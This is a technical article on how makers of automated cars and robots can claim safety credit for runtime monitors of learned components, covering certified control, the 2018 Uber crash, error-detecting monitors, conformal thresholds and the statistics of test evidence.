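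Weather makes a larger difference. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range tenfold, to 10 metres, which lowers the limit to about 12 m/s (44 km/h). Dense fog cuts the range to 1 metre. The program needs a point on the road in front of the obstacle, but the simulated lidar's lowest beam meets the road 3.9 metres away, so the guarantee does not hold in dense fog. The credit therefore also depends on the fog detector, as it would with any restriction on driving in fog.

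The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a pedestrian who walks into the car's path. The checker also stops intervening once the network has detected an object, so it protects against missed objects but not against bad decisions about detected ones. In the researchers' example, a deer jumps into the road and the checker stops braking when the network detects it, even if the car then hits it. The researchers accept this because hitting the deer may be safer than swerving or stopping in traffic, and the checker cannot determine which is safest.

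### Certified control

Chow and colleagues argue that an ordinary monitor cannot be verifiable, honest and sound at once. A verifiable monitor is simple enough to prove correct, an honest one intervenes only when there is real danger, and a sound one prevents accidents across a wide range of typical conditions. An emergency brake that acts too late to prevent some collisions is not sound. RSS can be honest and sound, but it depends on the car's full perception system, which nobody can verify.

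In snow, for example, lidar beams reflect off the flakes, and a simple monitor cannot distinguish these reflections from an obstacle. If the monitor brakes for a few reflections, it stops the vehicle on an empty road, but if it requires many, it may miss a motorcycle. A monitor that filtered out the snow properly would be much harder to verify.

In certified control, the complex controller does the difficult work and the monitor checks the result. With each proposed action, the controller must submit a certificate containing sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to include but cannot invent them.

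To continue straight ahead, the controller submits a certificate made up of lidar points from beyond the stopping distance. Each point is evidence that the line from the sensor to that point is clear. The monitor checks that the points span the lane and that no gap between them is too wide. The controller may leave out points it classifies as snow, but if it wrongly leaves out points from a real obstacle, a gap remains and the monitor rejects the certificate.

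The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate as long as the way ahead was clear. They then altered the controller so that it discarded plastic cables representing fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller.

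In one setting, the permitted gap is 3.5 cm at 3.7 metres and 90 cm at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At motorway distances, the certificate can therefore rule out a car but not a motorcycle. At 15 metres, the same angle gives a gap of about 14 cm, which is narrower than a pedestrian, so the certificate would be more useful in a city. However, it shows only that the lane is clear now, and does not rule out a pedestrian on the kerb who is about to step out.

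Certificates for lane markings were less convincing. The monitor checked that the proposed lane lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. The monitor caught several lane-detection errors on recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it also rejected certificates when traffic hid the lines or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which the researchers considered too slow for production.

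Bright reflections on a concrete barrier can also look like lane lines. To catch these, the researchers added lidar points to show that the lines lay on the road, and the monitor then rejected a strip of tape on a raised platform. However, this check depended on the controller's estimate of where the road surface was being correct, and every version of the monitor also depends on the sensors, brakes and steering working properly.

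### The Uber crash

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had detected her well before the impact, so a check for missed objects might not have helped. The unstable classification described earlier lasted almost until the end. From lidar data, the system classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, as unknown at 1.5 seconds and as a bicycle again at 1.2 seconds. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, quotes the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) finding that the system nevertheless tracked her until the crash. Under the rule in *Perception Simplex*, an object counts as detected if its position is roughly right, whatever its label, so the checker could well have stayed inactive.

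The car approached at 45 mph (20 m/s). At 2.6 seconds before impact it was about 50 metres away, and full braking on the dry road would have stopped it in about 25 metres. Assuming a normal walking pace, the pedestrian was still three to four metres to the side of the point of impact. A checker with her crossing speed could have triggered braking at that moment. One that relied on the car's world model would have lacked her correct path, and one that detected only objects directly ahead would have reacted in the last second or two, with barely enough distance left to stop.

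Even a correct alarm would have achieved little, because Uber had disabled or delayed the responses to it. According to the NTSB, the system was designed not to use emergency braking to lessen a collision and relied on the human operator to intervene. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. When Uber's system detected an emergency, it waited one second before responding, as a precaution against false alarms. At 20 m/s, the car would cover most of its stopping distance during that delay.

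The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. A safety case must therefore show that each safeguard is active in the mode in which the car will drive. It cannot take credit for an emergency brake that the driving software disables, even if the brake performed perfectly in the manufacturer's tests.

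### Conventional stacks in current cars

Some makers now run a conventional driving system in parallel with an end-to-end network, a single learned model that turns sensor data into a driving path. In its announcement of the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA describes an end-to-end AI stack for core driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. On the product page for the software, DRIVE AV, NVIDIA calls the classical stack's perception and planning "safety-certified". NVIDIA offers the same architecture for systems ranging from Level 2++, a marketing term for advanced assistance that a driver must supervise, to driverless operation at Level 4.

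Less formal sources describe how the two stacks interact. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that, according to NVIDIA vice president Sarah Tariq, the car chooses the safest and most comfortable of the proposed paths, usually the AI's. The software company Spyrosoft adds in *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy* that the Safety Force Field, a mathematically defined limit similar in purpose to RSS, can override both stacks.

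If these accounts are right, the choice between paths differs from the switch in Simplex, which acts at a boundary that engineers have derived from the simple controller's abilities. A component that weighs safety against comfort needs its own evidence that it never chooses a smooth path over a safe one. In 2018, Törngren and colleagues found a similar gap in safety reports from General Motors and Waymo, which described redundant systems but gave little detail on how the cars resolved conflicts between them.

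The credit also depends on what the conventional stack uses to perceive the road. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the Safety Force Field, as originally proposed, for relying on the same world model as the primary system. A separate perception stack could solve this, but a stack with a safety certificate may still contain neural networks. The CLA has no lidar, so it cannot use the geometric check from *Perception Simplex*. RoboHorizon reports that everything runs on a single chip, and a maker would have to address that chip as a possible common cause of failure.

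In the CLA, the driver remains responsible for intervening, so the safety case does not have to rely on the conventional stack alone. The safety case for a driverless version would need evidence of how often that stack detects a pedestrian the end-to-end network has missed, and how often the car then follows the conventional stack's path.

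## Can a monitor tell when a learned component is wrong?

A monitor can only partly tell when a learned component is wrong. In published tests, monitors miss a large share of errors, reject many correct outputs, or both. A monitor doesn't have the correct answer to compare with, so it has to infer errors from indirect signs, such as an unfamiliar image or two sensors that disagree. Some monitors have no such sign to use when the network overlooks a pedestrian completely.

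### What a monitor can measure

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by whether they check the operating conditions, the network's input, or the network's internal states and output.

| Kind of monitor | Signal | Possible alarm in the city car |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Weather, light, speed, position | The fog is thicker than the design allows |
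| Out-of-distribution detection | Distance between the image and the training data | The image is darker than almost any in training |
| Uncertainty | The network's confidence, or the spread of several predictions | Confidence in a pedestrian drops to 40% |
| Internal activations | Values inside the network | A layer produces values it never produced for correct outputs |
| Consistency | Changes over time, or differences between sensors | A pedestrian vanishes for one image and reappears |
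| Error prediction | A second model trained on the first one's errors | The second model predicts that the network has missed someone |

Rules about operating conditions are the easiest to verify. Most other monitors learn statistical patterns from data. An out-of-distribution detector may use reconstruction error, as SMIRK's autoencoder does, or record the usual range of brightness in the training images and flag anything outside it.

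To build an activation monitor, engineers record the range of values that one layer of the network produces when the network is right. The monitor raises an alarm when new values fall outside that range. Engineers can also measure uncertainty by comparing the answers of several separately trained networks, or by running one network repeatedly on the same input with random parts switched off. If the answers vary widely, the monitor treats the output as doubtful.

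### A scoring rule worked through

A classifier gives each class a raw score, z, and converts the raw scores into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest confidence monitor raises an alarm when the largest probability is low. Another common rule, the energy score, uses the sum itself:

energy score = ln(Σ exp(zⱼ)).

Suppose a network classifies parts of an image as pedestrian, vehicle or background. The monitor raises an alarm when the score for a classification falls below a threshold.

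| What is there | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Background | Largest probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in ordinary clothes | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 6.0 |
| Roadside sculpture | 2 | −3 | −4 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| Pedestrian in a long raincoat | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.99 | 6.0 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores, so the network appears equally sure in all three cases. The energy score also reflects how high the raw scores are. With a threshold of 4, the monitor raises an alarm for the sculpture, which the network mistook for a pedestrian, but not for the person in the raincoat, whom the network confidently classified as background.

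Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar objects score above it. One familiar object in 20 then causes a false alarm. A car that processes ten images a second, with one object in each, would get a false alarm every two seconds on average, so it could not brake for every alarm.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

A network can classify an unusual image correctly and an ordinary one incorrectly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a standard set of small photographs. The network classified about 94% of the original photographs correctly, and 80% after they were noticeably brightened. A monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs and accepted all the originals would discard mostly correct answers and miss the errors on about 6% of the originals.

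The researchers then tested how much a perfect out-of-distribution detector would help, which they could simulate because they knew which images came from outside the original data. They used 27 sets of unusual images and two network designs. When the unusual images showed classes the network was not trained on, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments. It missed a larger share when the images were altered versions of familiar ones.

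Those results depend on how many unusual images the test contains. Suppose a network gets 60 of 1,000 ordinary images wrong, and the test adds 1,000 images of unknown objects, which it necessarily gets wrong. A detector that flags every unknown object and nothing else catches 1,000 of the 1,060 errors, or 94%. With only 10 unknown objects per 1,000 ordinary images, it catches 10 of 70 errors, or 14%. City streets are probably closer to the second mix, so a high score in a test with many unusual images is poor support for a coverage figure.

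Guérin and colleagues recommend testing monitors directly on the network's errors. When they tested six methods this way, the methods compared differently than in the out-of-distribution test. They also found that leaving out training images the network had misclassified slightly improved one activation monitor. It caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at 68%.

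### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Three measures from the same research group make such tests easier to compare. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define them in terms of what happens to the whole system after each output. In the simplest version, each is a share of all test images:

- **Safety gain** is the share where the network is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm.
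- **Residual hazard** is the share where the network is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm.
- **Availability cost** is the share where the network is right and the monitor raises an alarm.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, so the share of errors the monitor catches is the safety gain divided by the error rate.

The researchers applied the measures to a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and emergency braking. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and most runs had smoke, sun flare or another disturbance in the image. One part of the monitor checked image contrast, and the other looked for objects that appeared too suddenly to be plausible. Per image, the safety gain was 0.187, the residual hazard 0.060 and the availability cost 0.065. The monitor therefore caught about three quarters of the errors, with a modest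 loss of availability.

The results were much worse when the researchers counted accidents and driving time. Without the monitor, about eight of the 53 runs (15%) ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of these, but with so few accidents, the data are compatible with a true prevention rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes the monitor look more effective than it would with realistic braking. The monitor cut the time the car spent driving by 80%, because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

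Dario and colleagues tested a combination of three monitors on a runway detector for landing aircraft. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, and the detector was wrong on 20% of the images. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, another checked simple image properties such as brightness, and the third checked the detector's activations.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected |
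|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 21% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Activations | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 41% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, the share of errors it caught would on average equal the share of images it rejected. The first two monitors did almost no better than that on these images. The activation monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as chance would, but it missed four in five. The combination caught about half the errors and wrongly rejected 31% of all images. The researchers conclude that this loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use.

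On deliberately damaged images, the monitors' ranking reversed. With the strongest noise, the detector failed on 82% of images. The image-property monitor rejected every image, which was reasonable for images this poor, while the activation monitor caught only 6% of the errors. The activation monitor examines the activations behind each runway the detector reports, so it probably had nothing to examine when the detector reported none.

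### Monitors that judge the conditions

The fuzzy-rule monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses the weather, road type, time of day and measures of image quality to predict whether an object detector will miss something. It does not examine the detector itself. From 6,127 labelled driving images, it learned ten groups of conditions and rated two of them unreliable. One of these was a clear night on a city street with a very dark, low-contrast image. Engineers can read such rules and use them to narrow the operational design domain.

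It performed poorly as a runtime monitor. The researchers excluded the two unreliable groups and tested the monitor on roughly 2,300 other images. The detector missed at least one object in about 40% of them. The monitor rejected about 4% of the images with missed objects and about 3% of all images, so it was only slightly better than chance. It caught none of the roughly 11 cases in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead.

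The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that its monitor increased safety more than other monitors did. The paper attributes the small gain to having already excluded the worst conditions, but the detector's 40% error rate left many errors for the monitor to catch. The tables imply error rates from 40% to 47% for the same detector, so all these figures are rough.

Vardal and colleagues at York trained a monitor on deliberately degraded images. They applied five levels of haze and five of blur, in every combination, to 4,110 images of German speed signs, which gave 25 data sets and 102,750 images. They then ran a sign classifier on each set and labelled the whole set according to the classifier's accuracy. If it was right at least 70% of the time, the label was normal operation. Between 40% and 70%, the car would have to limit its speed, and below 40% it would have to stop or hand over to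 a person.

A second network learned to assign single images to these three levels and was right 92% of the time. Always answering "normal" would have scored about 60%, because 15 of the 25 sets had that label. The researchers also shuffled the images before dividing them into training and test data, so the monitor was almost certainly trained on other versions of the signs it was tested on.

The 92% is not a detection rate for misread signs, because every image in a set has the same label whether or not the classifier read that sign correctly. In a "normal" set, the classifier may misread up to 30% of signs without an alarm. The monitor has mainly learned to recognise haze and blur. That could help enforce a limit on driving in fog, but the safety case would need separate evidence of how dangerous each level of haze or blur is.

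An independent test of a simpler monitor suggests how well such measurable conditions can be detected. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes fixed rules that flag blurred, dark or overexposed pictures in a weld inspection system at Renault. The French testing body LNE tried the rules on 11,000 images. They caught 90% to 100% of the badly degraded images, depending on the type of degradation, but between a fifth and a third of their alarms were false. Here too, the rules detect only bad pictures, and the system can still misjudge a weld in a clear one.

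### Objects that leave no detection

Many monitors score each object that the detector reports, so an object it misses gets no score. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for lidar-based detectors, notes that a missed object may produce no candidate detection, and therefore no low confidence value.

Older benchmarks for detecting unknown objects hid the problem. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that a detector trained on driving scenes reported no objects in 59% of the images in one part of the standard benchmark. The benchmark's scores excluded those images. Some of its supposedly unknown scenes also contained people and other classes the detectors had learned.

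The researchers removed such images, added others and checked the results by hand, which left 7,767 images. They then tested three detector designs with a range of monitoring methods, including confidence, energy and activation scores, and measured how many of the labelled unknown objects each method found. For objects similar to the known classes, such as a fox when the detector knows dogs, the methods identified about 14% on average. The unknown objects were least similar to the training data for the detectors trained on driving scenes. For those detectors, methods that use the output identified about 3% on average, and methods that use activations identified about 9%.

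These averages depend on the detector's confidence threshold, and a lower threshold would give the monitors more candidates to examine. The unknown objects also came from general photographs, not road scenes. But the results make it hard to credit this kind of monitor with catching unfamiliar obstacles. A geometric lidar check like the one in *Perception Simplex* is better suited to that task because it does not need to recognise the object.

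A monitor can avoid the problem by judging the whole image. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a second model to predict whether a detector had missed any person in a photograph. The model converts the detector's activations and the features from DINO, a general-purpose vision network, into two lists of 64 numbers each. It accepts the image if the lists, treated as vectors, point in similar directions, and predicts a missed person if they diverge.

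On 2,693 ordinary photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor's threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Random guessing would rate a randomly chosen bad image as worse than a randomly chosen good one 50% of the time. The monitor did so 92.9% of the time, while three out-of-distribution detectors did so between 52.5% and 54.3% of the time. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument that unfamiliarity is a poor sign of error on ordinary images. However, the comparison is somewhat uneven because only the new monitor was trained on labelled examples of missed people.

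Performance was worse on unfamiliar kinds of images. For photographs with rain, snow or fog, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six unfamiliar types, including sketches and cartoons, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts its results.

Even at 84.5%, the detector missed about one person in six in the images the monitor accepted. Many of those people may have been small or far away, and a car takes several images of each pedestrian, so this miss rate does not translate directly into an accident rate. The monitor also has to run the second vision network on each image, and the researchers have not yet studied the delay this causes.

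### Disagreement between sensors

The *Connected Dependability Cage* compares the outputs of a camera network and a lidar network, and raises an alarm if they differ too much on an object's class, distance or size. It compares them only within a zone around the car, whose size depends on speed and steering angle, because disagreements about distant objects would cause needless alarms.

The researchers installed this monitor, along with the one that detects unfamiliar situations, in a Volkswagen ID.3 and staged two scenes in a car park. In the first, they attached a picture of a car to a box. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network recognised no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop. In the second, a person lay on the road. The monitor for unfamiliar situations flagged the person's posture as unfamiliar, and the car stopped again. After the researchers retrained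 the camera network with recordings of that scene, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm.

These demonstrations show that the parts work together on a real car, but two scenes do not provide a detection rate or false-alarm rate. The researchers describe the evaluation as qualitative, and they had not yet tested the planned switch to a conventional perception system. With only two networks, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong, so stopping is the cautious response. If both networks miss the same pedestrian, they agree and the comparison gives no warning.

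### Setting an alarm threshold with conformal prediction

All of these monitors need a threshold, and conformal prediction is a way to choose one with a statistical guarantee. To limit missed errors, engineers calibrate the threshold on known failures. Suppose a monitor gives each encounter with a pedestrian a suspicion score, where a higher score means that the camera network is more likely to have missed someone. The procedure has four steps:

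1. Collect n separate encounters in which the network missed a pedestrian, and calculate the monitor's score for each.
2. Choose α, the largest acceptable probability that the monitor misses such a failure.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and calculate k = α × (n + 1), rounded down.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, and raise an alarm for any score at or above it.

With 99 failures and α at 5%, k is 5. If the five lowest scores are 0.11, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.31, the threshold is 0.31. If the network then misses another pedestrian, and this failure comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest five places, so the probability of a missed alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any monitor, however crude, and requires no knowledge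 of why the network fails.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 failures that engineers might have collected. An unlucky set makes the threshold too high, and in about one calibration in 20, the true probability of a missed alarm would exceed 9%. A safety case that needs confidence in one particular threshold should therefore use a stricter calculation or calibrate the monitor with more failures.

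The number of failures also limits how strong a guarantee can be. If k is below 1, no score can serve as the threshold, and the only safe choice is to raise an alarm every time. A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 failures, and a limit of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999. The city car would need the stricter limit to reach a coverage of 0.9999, even with perfect braking. At one missed pedestrian per 10,000 km, collecting that many failures would take about 100 million km of driving. Staged encounters would be quicker, but they would be useful only if they resembled those on the road.

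The procedure does not limit false alarms. The car will brake for any harmless encounter that the monitor scores above 0.31, and a useless monitor can meet the 5% limit by raising an alarm nearly every time. Engineers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate separately.

The guarantee also requires failures in operation to resemble those in the calibration data. Suppose the 99 failures come from summer, and in winter a fifth of the network's misses involve dark, wet coats that the monitor always scores as normal. If the monitor still misses 5% of the other failures, its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%, almost five times the stated limit. The rate can also exceed the limit if the camera network is retrained and starts failing in different situations, or if the calibration set leaves out misses that nobody noticed.

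### Failure detectors for robots

Learned control is also hard to monitor because a failure may develop over several seconds. A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", directly into robot movements. When it fails, there may be no single wrong output, because the gripper can drift a little further off course with every step.

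Detectors for these models therefore calculate a failure score throughout the task. *SAFE* (2025) derives its score from the model's internal activations. Another possible signal is consistency over time, but a monitor can only check this if the model's successive plans overlap. π0, a widely used model, plans 50 actions, carries out five and then plans again, so its plans overlap. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare.

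*FailureSpot* (2026) follows *SAFE* in using conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes during the task, because a score that is normal while the arm reaches for a cup may be suspicious once the arm should be holding it. The researchers calibrate this threshold on successful runs, so the guarantee is the reverse of the one above. At a level of 5%, at most about 5% of successful runs should trigger an alarm at any point during the run. A robot that completes 500 tasks a day could therefore stop needlessly 25 times. The guarantee does not limit the share of failures that the detector misses.

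A practical reason to calibrate on successes is that robot failures are expensive to collect and may damage equipment. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) starts from this shortage of failure data for robots that learn by imitation. But a safety case claims credit for the failures a monitor catches, so a test set of real failures is still needed to measure the share it misses.

Summary scores can hide the share of failures a monitor detects. *FailureSpot* compares detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of normal operation that raises no alarm. A balanced accuracy of 80% could mean that a detector catches 95% of failures with a 35% false alarm rate, or 65% of failures with a 5% false alarm rate, and these two detectors would receive very different credit in a safety case. *FailureSpot* also reports when the alarm comes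 relative to the start of the failure, which a safety case needs to show that the robot can still stop in time.

Failing a task is also different from creating a hazard. A robot can leave a cup on the table without endangering anyone, or move the cup as instructed but swing its arm through a space where someone is standing. A maker that wants credit for preventing injuries would have to label each test run by whether it was dangerous as well as whether it succeeded.

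The requirement that operation resemble calibration is especially hard to meet here, because makers promote these models for handling new tasks. *FailureSpot* calibrates its threshold on tasks from the detector's training and tests it on other tasks, where the 5% limit is no longer mathematically guaranteed. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more robust by including deliberately altered scenes in training and calibration. This can prepare a detector for the kinds of change the researchers included, but a robot in a new kitchen may encounter others.

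## How is the size of the credit calculated?

The credit a maker can defend is the lowest coverage consistent with its evidence. Establishing a coverage of 0.9999 directly takes tests in about 30,000 hazardous situations. Simulation and evidence about how engineers built the monitor can reduce that number, but both add assumptions that the maker has to defend in the safety case.

### Zero misses in n situations

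Suppose the monitor and fallback prevent the accident in all of n independent hazardous situations. The zero-event formula then applies with situations in place of kilometres, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

upper bound ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If a monitor misses none of n independent situations, the test supports a coverage of about 1 − 3/n at 95% confidence. Thirty situations without a miss therefore support a coverage of 0.90, and 30,000 support 0.9999. With one miss, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so a coverage of 0.9999 takes about 47,000 situations. Sixty images of the same pedestrian count as one situation because they are not independent.

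If the city car produces one hazardous situation per 10,000 km, it must drive 300 million km to encounter 30,000 of them, which is the same distance the maker hoped to avoid by crediting the monitor. A better network does not shorten this distance. If it produces only one hazardous situation per 10 million km, a coverage of 0.90 is enough, but encountering the 30 situations needed to show it still takes 300 million km. The accident target equals the rate of hazardous situations multiplied by the miss rate, so when the situations become rarer, the number needed falls in the same proportion and the distance does not change. The credit saves testing only if the maker can obtain hazardous situations faster than they occur in ordinary driving.

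### Do staged and simulated situations count?

A maker can stage encounters on a test track or simulate them, but it then chooses the mix of situations. Suppose the monitor misses one in 1,000 hazardous situations by day and one in 50 at night. If a fifth of the hazardous situations in real use occur at night, the overall miss rate is 0.0048. A test set with only 2% of its situations at night would give a rate of 0.0014.

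The maker can correct for this by weighting each result by how often that kind of situation occurs on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain that scenario tests can yield a failure probability only if these frequencies are known, so running every scenario in a catalogue is not enough by itself. They also found no rigorous method for converting a simulator's realism into a measurable safety risk.

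According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), running more simulations reduces sampling error but does not correct systematic modelling errors. For example, if simulated wet coats reflect more laser light than real ones, the simulation will overestimate the performance of a lidar monitor whether it is run 30,000 times or three million.

Simulated situations can count if the maker checks them against real ones. *Sim2Val* (2025) reconstructs recorded drives in a simulator and uses the differences between the real scenes and their simulated counterparts to correct a larger set of scenes that exist only in simulation. The researchers estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections from 138 pairs and 781 extra simulated scenes. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real scenes for the same precision. *Reliable and Scalable Robot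 Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) similarly uses a small number of real robot trials to correct the bias in many simulated ones.

The saving in *Sim2Val* depended on a correlation of 0.995 between the real and simulated results. A monitor's rare misses are harder to estimate than an average distance. If the real scenes contain no miss, the maker cannot check whether the simulator produces misses where real ones would occur. Even with the same nearly sixfold saving, showing a coverage of 0.9999 would take about 5,000 real situations.

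### How a monitor relaxes a test target

A maker can also use the monitor's measured detection rate to allow the network a higher failure rate in testing. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work through this for a network that recognises stop signs in Germany. The dangerous failure is to report that there is no stop sign when there is one, without any warning that the answer may be wrong. The calculation uses four quantities:

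- **The risk target, 0.002**, is the highest acceptable probability of such a failure.
- **The out-of-scope share, 0.0005**, is the probability that the network is in use outside the conditions it was tested for, such as across the French border. Nobody can test all those conditions, so the calculation assumes that the network always fails there.
- **The detection rate, 0.30**, is a lower bound on the share of in-scope failures that the monitor flags.
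- **The test failure rate** is an upper bound, derived from testing, on how often the network misses a sign within its scope.

The combined risk must stay within the target:

test failure rate × (1 − out-of-scope share − detection rate) + out-of-scope share ≤ 0.002.

Without a monitor, the permitted test failure rate is (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. With the monitor, it is (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005 − 0.30), or about 0.0021.

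The gain is small mainly because the monitor can be credited with only 30% of the failures. The other 70% remain, so the permitted rate rises by a factor of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4. In the example, the monitor flagged 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%, and the credited 30% is the lower bound at 99.99% confidence. At 95% confidence, the lower bound would be about 37% and the permitted rate about 0.0024. The monitor also does not reduce the risk from out-of-scope use, which takes up a quarter of the risk target.

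In a test with 100,000 images, the relaxed limit allows roughly 160 failures instead of 105. The network in the example had 200 failures and would still not pass. At 99.99% confidence, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.0026.

Labeling errors in the test data can cancel the gain. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong label might hide a dangerous failure, the permitted rate drops from 0.0021 to 0.0011. The maker could gain more from checking its labels than from adding this monitor.

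Kläs and colleagues also consider monitors that detect out-of-scope use. If half of that use happens abroad and a GPS check catches 99% of those cases, the permitted rate rises to 0.0025. They recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defence, but question assigning them a number in the calculation. Engineers can measure such a detector's false alarm rate on familiar inputs, but they cannot measure what share of out-of-scope inputs it catches because they have no representative sample of those inputs.

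### A monitor that may be perfect

Engineers may be able to claim more credit for a very simple monitor than tests alone could support, because they can argue that it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed this argument from work on the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. The station had two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it was free of faults, while the backup was hard-wired and far simpler.

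Engineers cannot normally multiply the failure probabilities of two such channels, because a difficult situation may defeat both. But if the simple channel is possibly perfect, they can use a different product:

probability that both fail ≤ probability that the complex channel fails × probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails. If it is imperfect, the proof assumes the worst case, that it fails whenever the complex channel does. The system can therefore fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. The probabilities of these two conditions can be multiplied because a design fault is either present or absent regardless of the situation, so its presence is independent of whether the complex channel fails on a given occasion.

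The assessor also has to allow for causes that affect both channels, such as a shared misunderstanding of the requirements. In one example, Littlewood and Rushby set this allowance at one in 100,000. The complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and the simple channel has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these two figures gives one in 100,000, and adding the allowance brings the total to about two failures in 100,000 demands. If both channels' figures improved to one in 10,000, the total would still be about one in 100,000, because the allowance would make up nearly all of it.

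The same reasoning applies to a monitor that watches a continuously operating system:

accident rate ≤ rate of failures from shared causes + network's failure rate × probability that the monitor is imperfect.

This version assumes that the fallback works after every alarm. In the city car, the network fails dangerously once per 10,000 km. If the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the second term is 0.1 accidents per million km. But if dirt on a shared sensor cover makes both the network and the monitor fail once per million km, the total is 1.1 accidents per million km, and verifying the monitor has made little difference to the total.

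The one in 1,000 reflects the assessor's confidence in the design, not how often each car's monitor fails per alarm. All the cars run the same design, so under the proof's worst-case assumption there is a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor protects none of them.

To use this argument, a maker needs a monitor that never violates its critical safety properties. The monitor should be simple enough for engineers to prove its software correct or generate it automatically from a formal specification. A single observed failure disproves the claim, and the maker must then replace the monitor. The learned monitors described earlier miss a measurable share of errors, so they cannot support this argument.

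The specification also has to capture the real danger. In 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled repeatedly. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor was working exactly as specified when it triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover.

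For this reason, Littlewood and Rushby treat the match between the specified property and the real event as a matter of reliability, not perfection. Engineers might prove that the car brakes whenever the lidar returns a certain number of points from the lane ahead, but they cannot prove that every pedestrian will return that many. The maker has to measure how often pedestrians do, and the 3/n bound applies again.

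### Combining prior confidence with test driving

Conservative Bayesian inference combines confidence in a design with the results of test driving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the claim that an automated vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. By the 3/n bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a fatality. In the Bayesian method, 95% confidence instead means that the assessor is 95% sure the car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate.

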